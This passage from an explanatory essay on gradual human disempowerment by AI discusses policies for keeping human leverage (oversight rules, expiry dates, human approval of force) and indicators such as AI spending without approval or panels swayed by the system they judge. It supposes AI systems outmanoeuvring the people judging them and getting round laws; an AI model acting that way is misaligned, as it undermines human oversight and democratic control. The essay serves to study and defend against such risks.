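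A local AI like this couldn't stop a superintelligent one, but it would give people a source that no large company controlled. The expiry date is a particularly good idea because the community then has to decide to keep the system, instead of having to fight to remove it.

A panel that judges an AI system could protect itself more simply. Its members could hear from human witnesses on both sides and discuss the evidence without using the system. If they had to question it, they could do so together, limit it to short answers and wait for someone to check its facts. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that these limits would remove much of the system's advantage, at least over well-prepared people.

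### Acting while people still have leverage

If people's bargaining power is going to shrink, they should use it while they have it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI profits, and limiting what AI systems can own. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures. They think limits on AI will mostly delay the process, because companies will try harder to get round a limit the more money it costs them. Countries that adopt strict limits alone may also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the whole process.

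Rules that keep people necessary at a few crucial points may be more valuable than rules that try to preserve every job. For example, a constitution could require human officers to approve any use of force against citizens, and elected representatives to renew an agency's use of AI every few years. Such rules would give people a chance to refuse while slowing economic growth only slightly.

People may not need to control AI systems directly, either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without doing so. Similarly, an aeroplane passenger chooses where to go without being able to fly the plane. The comparison fails if the pilot no longer needs passengers, so people would still need AI systems that cared about them, or laws and institutions that those systems couldn't easily get round.

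### Signs of lost influence

People can hand a task to AI without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that surviving people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If parliament can order the benefits agency to stop using its model, and officials can take over the work within a month, people have only delegated a job. But parliament's order may achieve nothing if the agency has dismissed everyone who could assess a claim.

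Governments could test this by switching off important systems from time to time and seeing whether people can do the work. Researchers could also track:

- how much money AI systems spend, and how many major decisions they make in large companies, without a person's approval
- how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and whether the decision stands
- how long it takes for an election or referendum to change what an automated agency does
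- whether strikes and boycotts win less than similar ones did before
- whether panels reach different verdicts when the system they are judging supplies their information

A change in one of these could have an innocent explanation. For example, officials may overrule a model less often because it has improved. It would be more worrying if several got worse together and attempts to reverse the trend kept failing.

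Countries will automate at different speeds, which should allow a fairer test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30% in one country and its government still did what voters wanted about as often as before, the third step of their argument would look too pessimistic. If governments did what voters wanted less often wherever they came to rely on taxes from AI companies, countries that had automated more slowly would still have time to act.
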